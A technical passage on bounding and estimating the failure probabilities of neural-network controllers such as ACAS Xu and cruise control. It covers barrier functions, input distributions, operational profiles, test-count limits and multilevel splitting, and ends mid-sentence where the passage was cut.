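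The unsafe event is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Encounters begin 40 seconds before the horizontal separation falls below 500 feet. In a trial with the intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the limit for the worst start depended heavily on how finely Katz and colleagues divided the state space:

| Splitting method | Cells | Computing time | Upper limit |
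|---|---|---|---|
| Only where the network's action changes | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Also in dangerous areas, coarsely | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Also in dangerous areas, finely | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| All methods together | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

All four rows describe the same controller. An engineer would learn nothing about it from the first row alone, and after the second might reject it in the mistaken belief that its failure probability is 37%.

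For the full system, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. It gave a limit of 0.0473 for encounters in which both aircraft start in level flight, and 0.0605 for the worst start, in which both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. These limits hold for every start, so they don't depend on how often each one occurs.

An upper limit of 6% is far too high to justify using a collision-avoidance system. But it assumes the worst start and a pilot deliberately modeled as clumsy, and it includes the remaining overestimation from the cells, so it isn't an estimate of how often the system fails. Katz and colleagues also checked the lookup table that the networks imitate and found similar, slightly lower probabilities. This suggests that much of the risk comes from the assumed encounters rather than the networks' errors. The comparison is informal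 because their method for the table doesn't guarantee an upper limit.

The model of motion is also too optimistic in one respect, because it draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the last. Under this model, the probability that an intruder accelerates downwards for ten seconds in a row is (1/3)¹⁰, or about 1 in 59,000, but a real pilot who decides to descend may well do that. Similarly, the probability that a pilot acts against an advisory for five seconds in a row is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000, although a pilot who has misunderstood an advisory would probably persist. Lasting mistakes are more dangerous than brief ones, so a model with the right probability for each second can still underestimate the risk of a whole encounter.

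### Which starts are safe enough

A single limit for the worst start may condemn a controller that is safe from nearly everywhere else. Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), instead look for the set of starts whose probability of failure is below a chosen threshold:

safe starts = { x in X₀ : p_N(x) < threshold }

The randomness they consider comes from the hardware, which has a stated probability of carrying out the network's chosen action wrongly. In their tests, the hardware performs each action twice in succession with probability 0.2. The physics is otherwise fully predictable.

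The method tracks boxes of states forward from the initial set. At each step it divides a box into parts in which the network always chooses the same action, then computes a box that encloses the result of each possible fault. This produces a finite model, and a standard probabilistic model checker finds the highest probability of failure from each starting box. If that probability is above the threshold, the method splits the box and tries again, which may reveal safe parts. Any start in a box that passes is certain to stay within the threshold in the model, but some starts in the rejected boxes may do so too.

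Bacci and Parker tested neural networks that balance a pendulum and a pole on a moving cart, and calculated upper limits on the probability of failure. For part of the pendulum's initial set, the limit over seven steps was exactly zero, so those starting states meet any threshold a regulator chooses. Fifty rounds of splitting the initial set into smaller regions enlarged the part shown to be safe. For the cart, the limits were close to zero across large parts of the initial set.

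An engineer could use such a map to restrict where the controller takes over, or to decide where retraining would help most. It is more useful for this than a single average because it shows which starting points carry the risk. But seven steps is a very short time, only 0.7 seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second. The pendulum already needed up to 225,000 states and about 50 minutes of computing. With two possible outcomes per action, one starting point can lead to 2⁷, or 128, sequences of faults in seven steps, and to about 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. The method can merge some of these, but following every branch soon becomes impractical.

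### Barrier functions

A stochastic barrier function avoids following the branches. It gives every state x a danger score B(x), and conditions on a single step then limit the risk over many steps. Mazouz and colleagues use these conditions:

- B(x) is never negative.
- B(x) is at most η for every start in the initial set.
- B(x) is at least 1 for every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, the expected score after one step is at most B(x) + β.

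If such a function exists, the probability of staying safe for N steps is at least

1 − (η + βN)

The proof adds β to the score for each remaining step, so the total after k steps is B(x) + β(N − k). At each step, the expected score rises by at most β and the allowance for the remaining steps falls by β, so the total never rises on average. It starts at no more than η + βN, and it is at least 1 if the system enters the unsafe set. A version of Markov's inequality for random processes shows that the probability of such a total ever reaching 1 is at most its starting value, so the probability of failure is at most η + βN.

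With η = β = 0.000001 and N = 1,000, the upper limit on the probability of failure is 0.000001 + 0.001, or about 0.001. Almost all of it comes from the second term, βN, which grows with the number of steps. At ten steps a second, 1,000 steps last 100 seconds. After an hour the limit is about 0.036, and after a million steps it exceeds 1 and gives no information.

The limit grows so steadily because β has to cover the worst state in the safe set. If the expected score rises sharply in one small region, β is large, and the formula adds it at every step, as if the system spent the entire run in that region. A small V can therefore make the limit useless even if the system rarely enters V.

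Mazouz and colleagues studied neural networks that predict the motion of a whole closed loop, with Gaussian noise added at each step, so their bounds apply to the learned model and not directly to a physical machine. For one pendulum model, they obtained β = 0.079 and a safety probability of at least 0.919, which is consistent with a horizon of one step. With the same barrier function, the guarantee would fall to zero by the thirteenth step, though a function chosen for a longer horizon might give a stronger guarantee.

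They then corrected the control in the most dangerous regions, about 24% of the regions in the finest division of the pendulum's states. This reduced β to 0.000001 and raised the guarantee to 0.999. At that β, extending the horizon to 1,000 steps would lower the guarantee by only another 0.001. Correcting the most dangerous regions can therefore improve the guarantee far more over a long run than over a single step, which strengthens the case for repairing V before judging the risk.

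If β were zero, the bound 1 − η would hold for any length of time. But β usually can't be zero when the noise is Gaussian and the safe set is bounded, because the system then has some chance of leaving the set at every step, and over unlimited time it almost certainly will. For such systems, calling the controller "99.9% safe" is meaningless without specifying the number of steps.

### A cruise-control result that depends on the horizon

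In the lecture slides *ProbStar Temporal Logic for Verifying Temporal Properties of Learning-enabled Systems*, Tran (2025) gives an example in which the answer changes completely with the time horizon T. The system is a neural cruise control with the same safe distance as the benchmark shared by verification tools. Tran computes the probability that at some step up to T the gap is unsafe and stays unsafe for the next five steps.

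This condition ignores brief dips below the safe distance that the controller corrects at once, so it comes closer to measuring harm than a condition on a single step. A violation still doesn't mean a crash, because at 30 metres per second a gap of 51 metres already counts as unsafe.

| Horizon T | Probability of a lasting unsafe gap |
|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.00000000337 to 0.00000000341 |
| 20 steps | 0.01902 to 0.01907 |
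| 30 steps | 0.0121 to 0.0125 |

Between 10 and 20 steps, the probability of a violation rises by a factor of more than five million, to about one run in 50. This may be because the cars start far enough apart that the follower needs more than ten steps to get too close. An engineer who checked only ten steps would miss most of the failures and conclude that the controller almost never fails.

If all three rows describe the same system and starting states, the last row can't be right. A run that has met the condition by step 20 has also met it by step 30, so the probability over 30 steps must be at least 0.01902, but the reported upper limit is 0.0125. The slides also describe the property in words, saying that if the gap is unsafe, it remains unsafe for five steps. That reading doesn't solve the problem, because the probability that this holds throughout a run can't rise as the run gets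 longer, and the reported figures rise and then fall.

The method of calculation may explain the fall at 30 steps. The probabilities that the condition begins at step 12 and at step 13 can't be added together, because many of the same runs satisfy both. The exact formula adds the probabilities of the single events, subtracts those of all pairs, adds back those of all triples, and so on. This can involve about two million terms with 21 possible starting steps, and about two billion with 31. Tran notes that the result can be estimated instead, and that the largest single probability is a lower limit. An estimate that left out part of the sum could be too low at 30 steps, but the slides don't say how Tran obtained each figure. A modest error wouldn't account for the large jump between 10 and 20 steps. But until the fall at 30 steps is explained, none of the three figures should be the sole basis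 for a decision.

Tran and colleagues report a steadier result for cruise control in their paper on StarV. For a network with five layers of 20 neurons and a property taken from an earlier study, the satisfaction probability is 0.9512 at 10, 20, 30 and 50 steps. The remaining 4.88% probably reflects starts outside the analysed set, not violations. A rival method, which computes the margin by which a run satisfies the property, gave positive margins at all four horizons, which suggests that every analysed start satisfies it.

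The arithmetic supports this reading. Four quantities vary at the start of the shared benchmark: the positions and speeds of the two cars. A Gaussian variable stays within 2.5 standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.98758, and

0.98758⁴ ≈ 0.9512

So 0.9512 is the probability one would expect if the property held from every start that StarV examined, with each variable cut off at 2.5 standard deviations. That would also explain why the probability doesn't change with the horizon. The rival method's lowest margin does change, falling from 26.9 at 30 steps to 24.1 at 50, which is an early sign that the system is moving towards its limit. The two cruise-control results concern different properties, so the 0.9512 neither confirms nor contradicts the slides.

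### Repeated exposure

Even if a single run is short and its risk is small, people may repeat it many times. If each of n independent runs has a probability p of violating the property, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This is close to np when np is well below 1. The table shows the formula's results for ACAS Xu network 1-6 and property P2, for which StarV's exact calculation and random sampling gave very different values of p.

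| Independent encounters | At least one violation, p = 0.00000907 (StarV) | At least one violation, p = 0.0000004 (sampling) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 60% | 3.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 33% |

Both values look negligible for one encounter. Over a million encounters, a violation is nearly certain at the first value and less likely than not at the second. A violation of P2 isn't a collision, so near certainty need not be a concern. But the same arithmetic applies to events that do cause harm. To keep the chance of one or more such events in a million encounters below 1%, the probability per encounter would have to be below about 0.00000001.

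The formula assumes that runs are independent, but real runs often resemble each other. Suppose 10,000 encounters consist of 100 groups of 100 identical encounters, because the same aircraft fly the same routes. Only 100 draws are then independent, and with StarV's value the probability of at least one violation falls from 8.7% to about 0.09%. The expected number of violations is still 0.09, because any violation occurs in all 100 encounters of its group. A long period without violations is therefore weaker evidence of safety when runs are similar than when they are independent.

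### How bad a violation is

A safety property usually does not distinguish between minor and serious violations. In the cruise-control problem, a gap one metre short of the safe distance and a crash both count as violations. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) proposes checking a network's outputs against nested sets instead. The smallest set contains the outputs that are fully safe. A larger set adds outputs that are worse but tolerable, which the paper calls "abstract safe". Outputs outside the larger set are unsafe.

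Their introductory example is a robot that reads road signs. If it mistakes a "yield" sign for a "stop" sign, it has made an error, but a stop sign still requires it to be careful. If it mistakes the "yield" sign for a 50 mph limit, it may drive straight on. Under an ordinary property, both errors would count as equally bad.

The grading can also save computation. A verifier's bounds may show only that the network will choose one of two outputs. An ordinary verifier then has to split the inputs further to determine which, but one that uses the grading can stop if both outputs are tolerable. The problem remains NP-complete in the worst case, so savings aren't guaranteed.

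Marzari and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot that has to follow a person without hitting anyone. They chose three dangerous situations and disturbed the robot's camera image in three ways: a patch of bright light, slight noise over the whole image, and black pixels from a damaged sensor. The levels were limits on the robot's speed and turning.

| Situation | Bright patch | Noise | Damaged sensor |
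|---|---|---|---|
| Person approaches from the front | Tolerable | Tolerable | Unsafe |
| Person moves away | Safe | Tolerable | Tolerable |
| Person approaches from behind | Safe | Safe | Safe |

A yes-or-no check against the strict limits would fail in five of the nine cases. Only one of these, the case with damaged sensors, exceeds the tolerable level. An engineer can see from this that damaged sensors should be dealt with first, which a list of five failures would not show.

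The levels depend on the analyst's judgement, as Marzari and colleagues acknowledge. They also grade the network's output rather than its consequences. Backing away slowly while turning is rated "tolerable" when a person approaches, but whether the robot avoids the person depends on how fast the person is walking. An engineer could grade the consequences by applying the same idea to the closed loop, with one unsafe set for gaps below the safe distance, a smaller one for gaps below 10 metres and a third for collisions. The violation probabilities for all three sets would give much more information about harm than the first alone.

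Levels still treat a collision at walking pace the same as one at motorway speed. If engineers can measure the severity of each run, for example by the speed of impact, they can look at the whole distribution of severity. Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, is the average severity of the worst runs, such as the worst 1 in 10,000.

Two controllers can violate their safety property equally often but cause different harm. In a hypothetical example, both violate it in one run in 1,000. Every violation by the first controller leads to an impact at 2 metres per second. For the second, one violation in ten leads to an impact at 20 metres per second, and the rest are harmless.

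| Measure | First controller | Second controller |
|---|---|---|
| Violation probability | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Average impact speed over all runs | 0.002 m/s | 0.002 m/s |
| Average over the worst 1 in 1,000 | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| Average over the worst 1 in 10,000 | 2 m/s | 20 m/s |

The first three measures can't distinguish the controllers, although the first controller causes bumps and the second could kill someone. The fourth measure can, but only because the chosen tail is narrow enough to exclude the harmless violations. Someone has to choose the tail's size in advance, and measuring a narrow tail requires many runs, because a million simulated runs contain only 100 of the worst 1 in 10,000.

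The comparison also depends on the scale used to measure harm. Impact energy grows with the square of speed, so if energy replaces speed, the second controller's average over all runs is ten times the first's. An expected-harm calculation with a realistic injury scale would therefore show much of the difference without a special measure of the tail. Conditional value at risk is most useful to a regulator who wants to limit the worst accidents even when they contribute little to the average.

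## Which distribution of initial states the probability assumes

Every violation probability depends on how often each initial state occurs. A verifier can prove where the violating region V lies, but the network's weights contain no information about how often a car will start there. Engineers have to estimate that frequency from another source, and when V is small, their estimate can change the violation probability more than any improvement in the verification tools.

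### One region, four probabilities

Network A, the braking controller, fails at gaps between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. The normal distributions in the table stop at 0 and 100 metres.

| Assumption about the gaps | Violation probability |
|---|---|
| Normal, mean 50 m, standard deviation 10 m | 0.0000013 |
| All gaps from 0 to 100 m equally likely | 0.001 |
| Normal, mean 85 m, standard deviation 10 m | 0.0038 |
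| An opponent who knows V chooses the gap | 1 |

Because V is so narrow, the probability of a violation is almost exactly the width of V times the probability density at 90.05 metres. Moving the mean from 50 to 85 metres makes a violation about 2,900 times as likely, although the network and V stay the same. In the earlier comparison with an abrupt but safe controller, network A was the better choice if its violation probability was below 0.002. This condition holds in the first two rows but not in the last two.

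Smaller errors matter too when V is far from the mean. If the mean is 50 metres but the standard deviation is 12 metres instead of 10, the probability rises about tenfold, from 1.3 to 12.7 in a million.

A uniform distribution depends on how the engineer describes the state, so it is not a neutral choice even for someone who knows nothing about traffic. The engineer could instead describe each gap by the highest speed from which the car could stop within it, which is proportional to the square root of the gap. If all those speeds are equally likely, V has a probability of 0.00053, about half the earlier figure.

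The distribution doesn't affect the violation probability if every state in the initial set violates the property, or if none does. StarV found violations on every input it analysed for two of the ACAS Xu networks, so the probability is 1 under any distribution over those inputs.

### What the published tools assume

Marzari and colleagues assume a uniform distribution, StarV uses truncated Gaussians, and Boetius and colleagues let the user choose the distribution. Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda report in *Probabilistic verification of neural networks* that the StarV tests on ACAS Xu set each Gaussian's mean to the midpoint of the input's permitted range and its standard deviation to a sixth of the range's width.

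This rule has odd consequences for property P2, which covers distant, slow intruders. The angle to the intruder ranges from −180 to 180 degrees, so the rule makes an intruder straight ahead 90 times as likely as one straight behind. The intruder's speed ranges from 0 to 60 feet per second, so its average is 30, or about 20 miles per hour. These figures come from the shape of the input box, not from flight records.

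Li and colleagues also assume Gaussian inputs, because Gaussians are "the most popular models for noises in practice". That is a fair reason when the distribution describes a sensor's error around one true value. But a Gaussian over the whole input box of P2 describes how often aircraft meet different encounters, and there is no general reason for that distribution to be Gaussian.

The published probabilities are still useful for comparing tools, because each tool can use the same distribution of initial states. But they don't estimate how often an aircraft in service would violate P2. Bak and Tran's collision rate isn't a forecast for real airspace either, because they sampled the initial states uniformly.

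In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, Mangal, Nori and Orso argue that it might be reasonable to call a network robust if it fails only at very unlikely inputs. They acknowledge that the input distribution is usually unknown, but say that engineers can approximate it from the available data. However, data give the least information about very unlikely inputs, which are the ones their argument relies on.

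### Estimating how often each state occurs

Software engineers faced this problem long before they had neural controllers. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, recommends building an operational profile, "a quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". For example, Musa (1999) lists the operations of a telephone service with probabilities that sum to 1, including 0.18 for one kind of answered voice call, 0.17 for the same kind of call without an answer, and 0.15 for a fax.

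A controller's inputs are continuous, so its operational profile is a probability density rather than a list. *Operational profiles*, a University of Washington lecture slide, defines the profile as the density over the entire input space that best represents how inputs will arise during the software's lifetime. For a controller, this density is the distribution μ in μ(V).

Manufacturers of automated vehicles also define an operational design domain, which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a system is designed for. The domain determines which states are permitted, and the profile describes how often each one occurs, so changing the domain changes the profile. If network A operates only on roads where gaps are between 50 and 100 metres, and all gaps in that range are equally likely, its violation probability doubles to 0.002.

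A million starts recorded in existing cars can be too few to estimate μ(V) reliably by counting those in V. If gaps follow the normal distribution with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres, a million recorded starts would contain 1.3 starts in V on average, and 27% of records of that size would contain none.

One remedy is to count the starts in a wider band. About 229 of the million starts would have gaps between 85 and 95 metres. V takes up a hundredth of that band, so an engineer who assumed that gaps were spread evenly across it would estimate 2.3 violations per million. This estimate is too high, because most of those starts have gaps near 85 metres, but it is based on hundreds of observations instead of one or two.

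Another remedy is to fit a formula to all the data and use its value at 90 metres. This uses every observation, but the result depends on whether the formula is accurate where there is hardly any data. Suppose 99% of starts follow the normal distribution, and the other 1% come from a type of junction where all gaps from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely. The true violation probability is then 11.3 in a million, nearly nine times what the normal distribution alone gives. A record of 1,000 starts would include only about four junction starts with gaps below 20 or above 80 metres. The normal distribution already puts about three starts there, so the engineer might not notice the extra four.

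Engineers who know where V is can look for roads and times of day that produce gaps of about 90 metres, collect extra data there, and weight the results by the share of driving that takes place in those conditions. They could still miss a situation that nobody thought to sample.

### Two limits on the effect of a wrong distribution

Even a careful estimate of the distribution will be partly wrong. Let μ be the assumed distribution and ν the true one. The total-variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of states. V is such a set, so

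ν(V) ≤ μ(V) + δ

If μ(V) is one in a million and δ is 0.01, the limit is 0.010001. Almost all of it comes from δ, so calculating μ(V) more precisely would not help. The limit is this high because the distance does not show where the two distributions differ, and the entire 1% difference could lie in V.

The second limit compares densities. If the true density is never more than K times the assumed density, then adding up the probability over V gives

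ν(V) ≤ K × μ(V)

With K = 10 and μ(V) at one in a million, the bound is one in 100,000. The bound stays small when μ(V) is small, but it relies on a stronger assumption. If ν assigns positive probability to a set of states that has probability zero under μ, no finite K is large enough.

The table compares the two limits when an engineer assumes a normal distribution with a mean of 50 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. Under that assumption, network A has 1.3 violations per million starts, the same unit used in the last three columns.

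| True distribution | δ | K | True violations | Limit from δ | Limit from K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean is 51 m | 0.040 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 40,000 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation is 12 m | 0.088 | 38 | 12.7 | 88,000 | 50 |
| 1% of starts come from the junctions | 0.0057 | 674 | 11.3 | 5,700 | 880 |

If the mean is wrong by one metre, the first limit is useless, but the second is still close to the true value. The second limit is much looser in the last row because K has to cover gaps near 0 and 100 metres, where the assumed density is tiny.

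But the proof of the second limit uses the densities only inside V, where the true density is less than ten times the assumed one in all three rows. An engineer who could justify K = 10 for gaps of about 90 metres would get a limit of 13 per million in every case, which is another reason to locate V as well as measure it.

Engineers can also recalculate the probability under several distributions. With branch and bound, this takes little extra work because only the weights of the boxes change. But the undecided boxes may get more weight, which widens the interval. After eleven rounds, the interval for network A's violation probability was 0.00049 to 0.00146 with uniform gaps. With the same boxes and a mean gap of 85 metres, it is about 0.0018 to 0.0055. The limit of 0.002 lies inside this interval, so the calculation would need more rounds to show whether network A meets it.

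### Calculating with a set of distributions

Goubault and colleagues calculate limits that hold for a whole set of distributions, instead of choosing a few to test. They describe each input by a probability box, which gives, for every x, a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the input is at most x. For example, a probability box can represent a Gaussian whose mean and variance are uncertain.

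To calculate with it, they replace the box by a list of intervals, each with a weight. The weight is the probability that the input lies somewhere in that interval, and nothing more is known about where. The probability of V then has two limits:

total weight of intervals inside V ≤ probability of V ≤ total weight of intervals that touch V

Suppose an engineer knows only that 0.5% of gaps are between 80 and 100 metres. Only part of that interval lies in V, so the violation probability is between 0 and 0.005. If the engineer also learns that 0.02% of gaps are between 89.5 and 90.5 metres, the upper limit falls to 0.0002. The method does not assume that gaps are spread evenly within an interval, so it needs detailed data to give a low upper limit.

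For a network with several inputs, Goubault and colleagues combine the intervals into boxes and compute a shape that encloses the outputs from each box. They use zonotopes, symmetrical shapes with flat sides, because these keep track of quantities that depend on the same inputs. Each shape has the same weight as its box, and the same rule gives limits on the probability of an unsafe output.

They show the effect of the distribution with a toy network that has two inputs, the first between −2 and 2 and the second between −1 and 1. The probability that the second output is at least 2 is about 0.25 with uniform inputs and 0.066 with truncated normal ones. The second output reaches 2 only when the first input is at least 1, and the normal distribution puts less probability there. If the first input's standard deviation is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.66, the probability is between about 0.02 and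 0.06.

The inputs may also depend on each other in unknown ways. For normally distributed inputs, a simpler version of the method that uses intervals instead of zonotopes gives an upper limit on the probability of 0.2 if the inputs are independent and 0.59 if their dependence is unknown. The true probability is about 0.066 in both cases because only the first input matters, so the higher limit comes entirely from the method's approximations.

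The version with zonotopes requires independent inputs. For P2 and ACAS Xu network 1-6, it bounded the violation probability between 0 and 0.020 in 46 seconds. The faster version of StarV took more than four times as long and gave an upper bound more than twice as high. Both calculations used the same Gaussian distribution, so the comparison doesn't show how wide the range would be for a realistic set of distributions.

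Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, warn that reducing partial knowledge to one precise distribution can create "a false sense of confidence". They extend the method to allow uncertain weights, so an engineer could enter "between 0.1% and 0.5% of gaps". They also let the dependence between inputs be uncertain by allowing any copula between two limits. A copula is a function that combines the distributions of separate inputs into a joint distribution.

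The resulting bounds hold for every distribution that fits the stated information. But the computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons in a layer, and Pifarre-Esquerda and colleagues leave an implementation to future work. Nobody has yet shown that the method gives useful bounds for a real controller. *Distributionally Robust Statistical Verification with Imprecise Neural Networks* proposes a statistical alternative for systems too large for such calculations. Its guarantees also cover a family of distributions.

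These methods still require judgement, because someone has to choose the set of distributions. If it includes every normal distribution with a mean between 50 and 85 metres and a standard deviation of 10, the upper limit for network A is 0.0038. A regulator who required the limit to hold for the whole set would have to use that figure, even if a mean of 85 metres seemed unlikely.

### Why the distribution can change after deployment

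The controller affects which states occur. Suppose the existing controller's records show normally distributed gaps with a mean of about 50 metres and a standard deviation of 10 metres. Network A drives more cautiously and keeps gaps of about 85 metres, with the same spread. Calculated from the old records, its violation probability is 1.3 in a million, but after the switch it is 3,800 in a million. Engineers can reduce this error by simulating the closed loop with the new controller or running a limited trial, but they would have to repeat the work after any retraining.

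People may also adapt to the controller. A driver who comes to trust it may start using it in heavy rain or dense traffic. Other drivers may move into the longer gaps it leaves, which would produce short gaps that were rare in the original data.

Opponents are a different problem because they look for V on purpose. Anyone with a copy of the network can use a verifier to find a violating state. That state may be easy to reach, because a driver in front can let the gap shrink slowly until network A passes through the strip at 90 metres.

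If an opponent controls a share a of all starts and always succeeds, the violation probability becomes

(1 − a) × μ(V) + a

If a is one in 100,000 and μ(V) is 1.3 in a million, this is 11.3 in a million, so most violations would be deliberate. The limit based on total-variation distance is realistic here, because an opponent moves probability into V. No analysis of the network can determine a, because it depends on who wants to cause a crash and what stops them. Repairing the network to remove V protects against this kind of attack without an estimate of a.

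A manufacturer that knows where V is can also watch for changes in the distribution by counting how often its cars enter V. If 10,000 cars each start once a day, we would expect about one entry every 76 days under the original estimate of 1.3 in a million. If the mean gap has moved to 85 metres, there will be about 38 entries on the first day.

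## How far a very small probability can be trusted

Suppose an engineer chooses a distribution of starting states and calculates that a controller will violate its safety property with a probability of one in a billion. That figure will be wrong if the calculation, the software or the model behind it is wrong. Engineers can rarely check a probability this small by running the controller many times and counting the violations.

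### How many tests a claim needs

If a controller violates its safety property with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it passes all of n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure probability is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a limit of 0.003, and a limit of one in a billion requires three billion. If one of the n trials fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

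Three billion trials are feasible for a small network tested on its own. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) ran a six-input network on ten billion random samples in about three minutes. Running that many trials is harder in a closed loop, and hardest with real vehicles, where each trial takes as long as the journey it tests.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long such tests would take. Its example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in ten billion hours. The table shows the expected wait for that failure.

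| Copies on test | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A reliable estimate also needs more than one failure, so the test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to 1.3 years. This exception doesn't apply to a flight controller, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

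Repairing faults and extrapolating the improvement does not help either. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Under their assumptions, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without a failure should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. To expect a billion failure-free hours with even odds, the observer must therefore already have seen a billion. Any much greater confidence must come mostly from what the observer believed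 before the tests.

Computers have since become much faster, and Littlewood and Strigini accept in a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), that very long simulated tests are now feasible. In such tests, the weak points are the test equipment and the program that decides whether each run passed. Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence.

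### Adding evidence from before the tests

Engineers usually know something about a controller before they test it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, combine that knowledge with a test record by a method called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify a complete prior, and when the tests produce no failures, its shape strongly affects the answer. Zhao and colleagues ask for only two things:

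- a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal, ε;
- a floor that the rate can't go below, because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is.

Many priors fit these statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate meets the required limit p, and reports that confidence. If n trials produce no failures, the least favourable prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above p. The confidence is then at least

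θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The table applies this formula to a required limit of one in a billion and a goal of one in 100 billion.

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.2 billion |
| 50% | 3.0 billion |
| 90% | 755 million |
| 94% | 195 million |
| 95% | None |

Someone who starts out 90% confident needs 755 million trials, which is a quarter of what the 3/n rule requires but still far too many for real vehicles. The number becomes manageable only when the engineer is almost convinced already. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that the method could make the required testing feasible where prior confidence is fairly high. The 95% here is the probability that the failure rate is below the limit, whereas under the 3/n rule it is the minimum probability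 that a controller above the limit would have failed at least once.

A single failure can overturn the conclusion. For the engineer with 90% prior confidence, if the floor is one in 10¹⁵ and one of the 755 million trials fails, the guaranteed confidence drops from 95% to about 0.002%. Under the least favourable prior, a controller that met its goal would now fail only at the floor rate, so even one failure would be almost impossible. Few engineers would believe that, but their two statements don't rule it out.

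The formula also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate, so the controller and its surroundings must not change during the tests. Zhao and colleagues suggest that θ could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, or formal verification of the network. If it comes from formal verification, θ is partly a judgement about how often such proofs are wrong.

Poor records are another problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that, much like a guard, can override an automated car's plans. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by intervening needlessly. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor must allow for every possible mix of the two. Salako and Muhammad show that attempts to use such logs cautiously can still produce dangerously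 optimistic conclusions. Better logs are hard to collect because once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe whether it would otherwise have crashed.

### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Simulation can reach very small probabilities with far fewer runs if each run says how close the controller came to failing. Webb and colleagues use a technique called multilevel splitting. It needs a score s that rises as the network's output approaches a violation and reaches 0 when the violation occurs. With thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0, the violation probability is a product:

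P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ L_(K−1))

Network A, the braking controller, fails at gaps between 90.0 and 90.1 metres. Suppose that all gaps from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely and that the braking gets steadily worse as the gap approaches 90.05 metres from either side. A tenth of all gaps lie within 5 metres of that point, a tenth of those lie within half a metre, and a tenth of those lie in V. The probability of V is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001. A probability of one in a billion is the product of nine such factors, each easy to estimate.

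Webb and colleagues choose the thresholds as they go:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs and keep the tenth with the highest scores. The lowest score among these becomes the threshold.
2. Copy the survivors until there are 10,000 inputs again.
3. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take its score below the threshold.
4. Repeat with a higher threshold until it reaches 0, then multiply the fractions that survived.

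For a probability of one in a billion, this method takes roughly 80 million runs of the network. Plain sampling would need 100 billion runs to find about a hundred violations.

Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had checked 500 properties of this network and found that it violated 172. Multilevel splitting found violations of all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Plain sampling missed eight of them, even with ten billion inputs each. Where violations were common enough for plain sampling to measure, the two methods' estimates agreed closely.

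But the result is an estimate, not a sound bound or a confidence bound, and it can be wrong if the random steps don't spread the copies properly. The user also sets a minimum probability, and the method returns zero once its running estimate falls below that. Webb and colleagues warn that the method may therefore miss violations that an opponent could find.

The score can also lead the search to the wrong place. Suppose that network A comes close to failing at gaps of about 20 metres but never does, and that V is a strip one millimetre wide at 90 metres, with good braking on both sides. In about 90% of runs, all of the first 10,000 inputs would miss V. In those runs, the highest scores would be near 20 metres, all the copies would gather there, and the method would return zero. Most repeat runs would give the same wrong answer, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that the answer is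 right.

A proof can make the search safer. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, first compute a region that must contain every violation, and then use sampling to estimate how much of it really violates the property. The same idea extends the 3/n rule. If the enclosing region W has probability μ(W), and n random draws from W find no violation, then with 95% confidence

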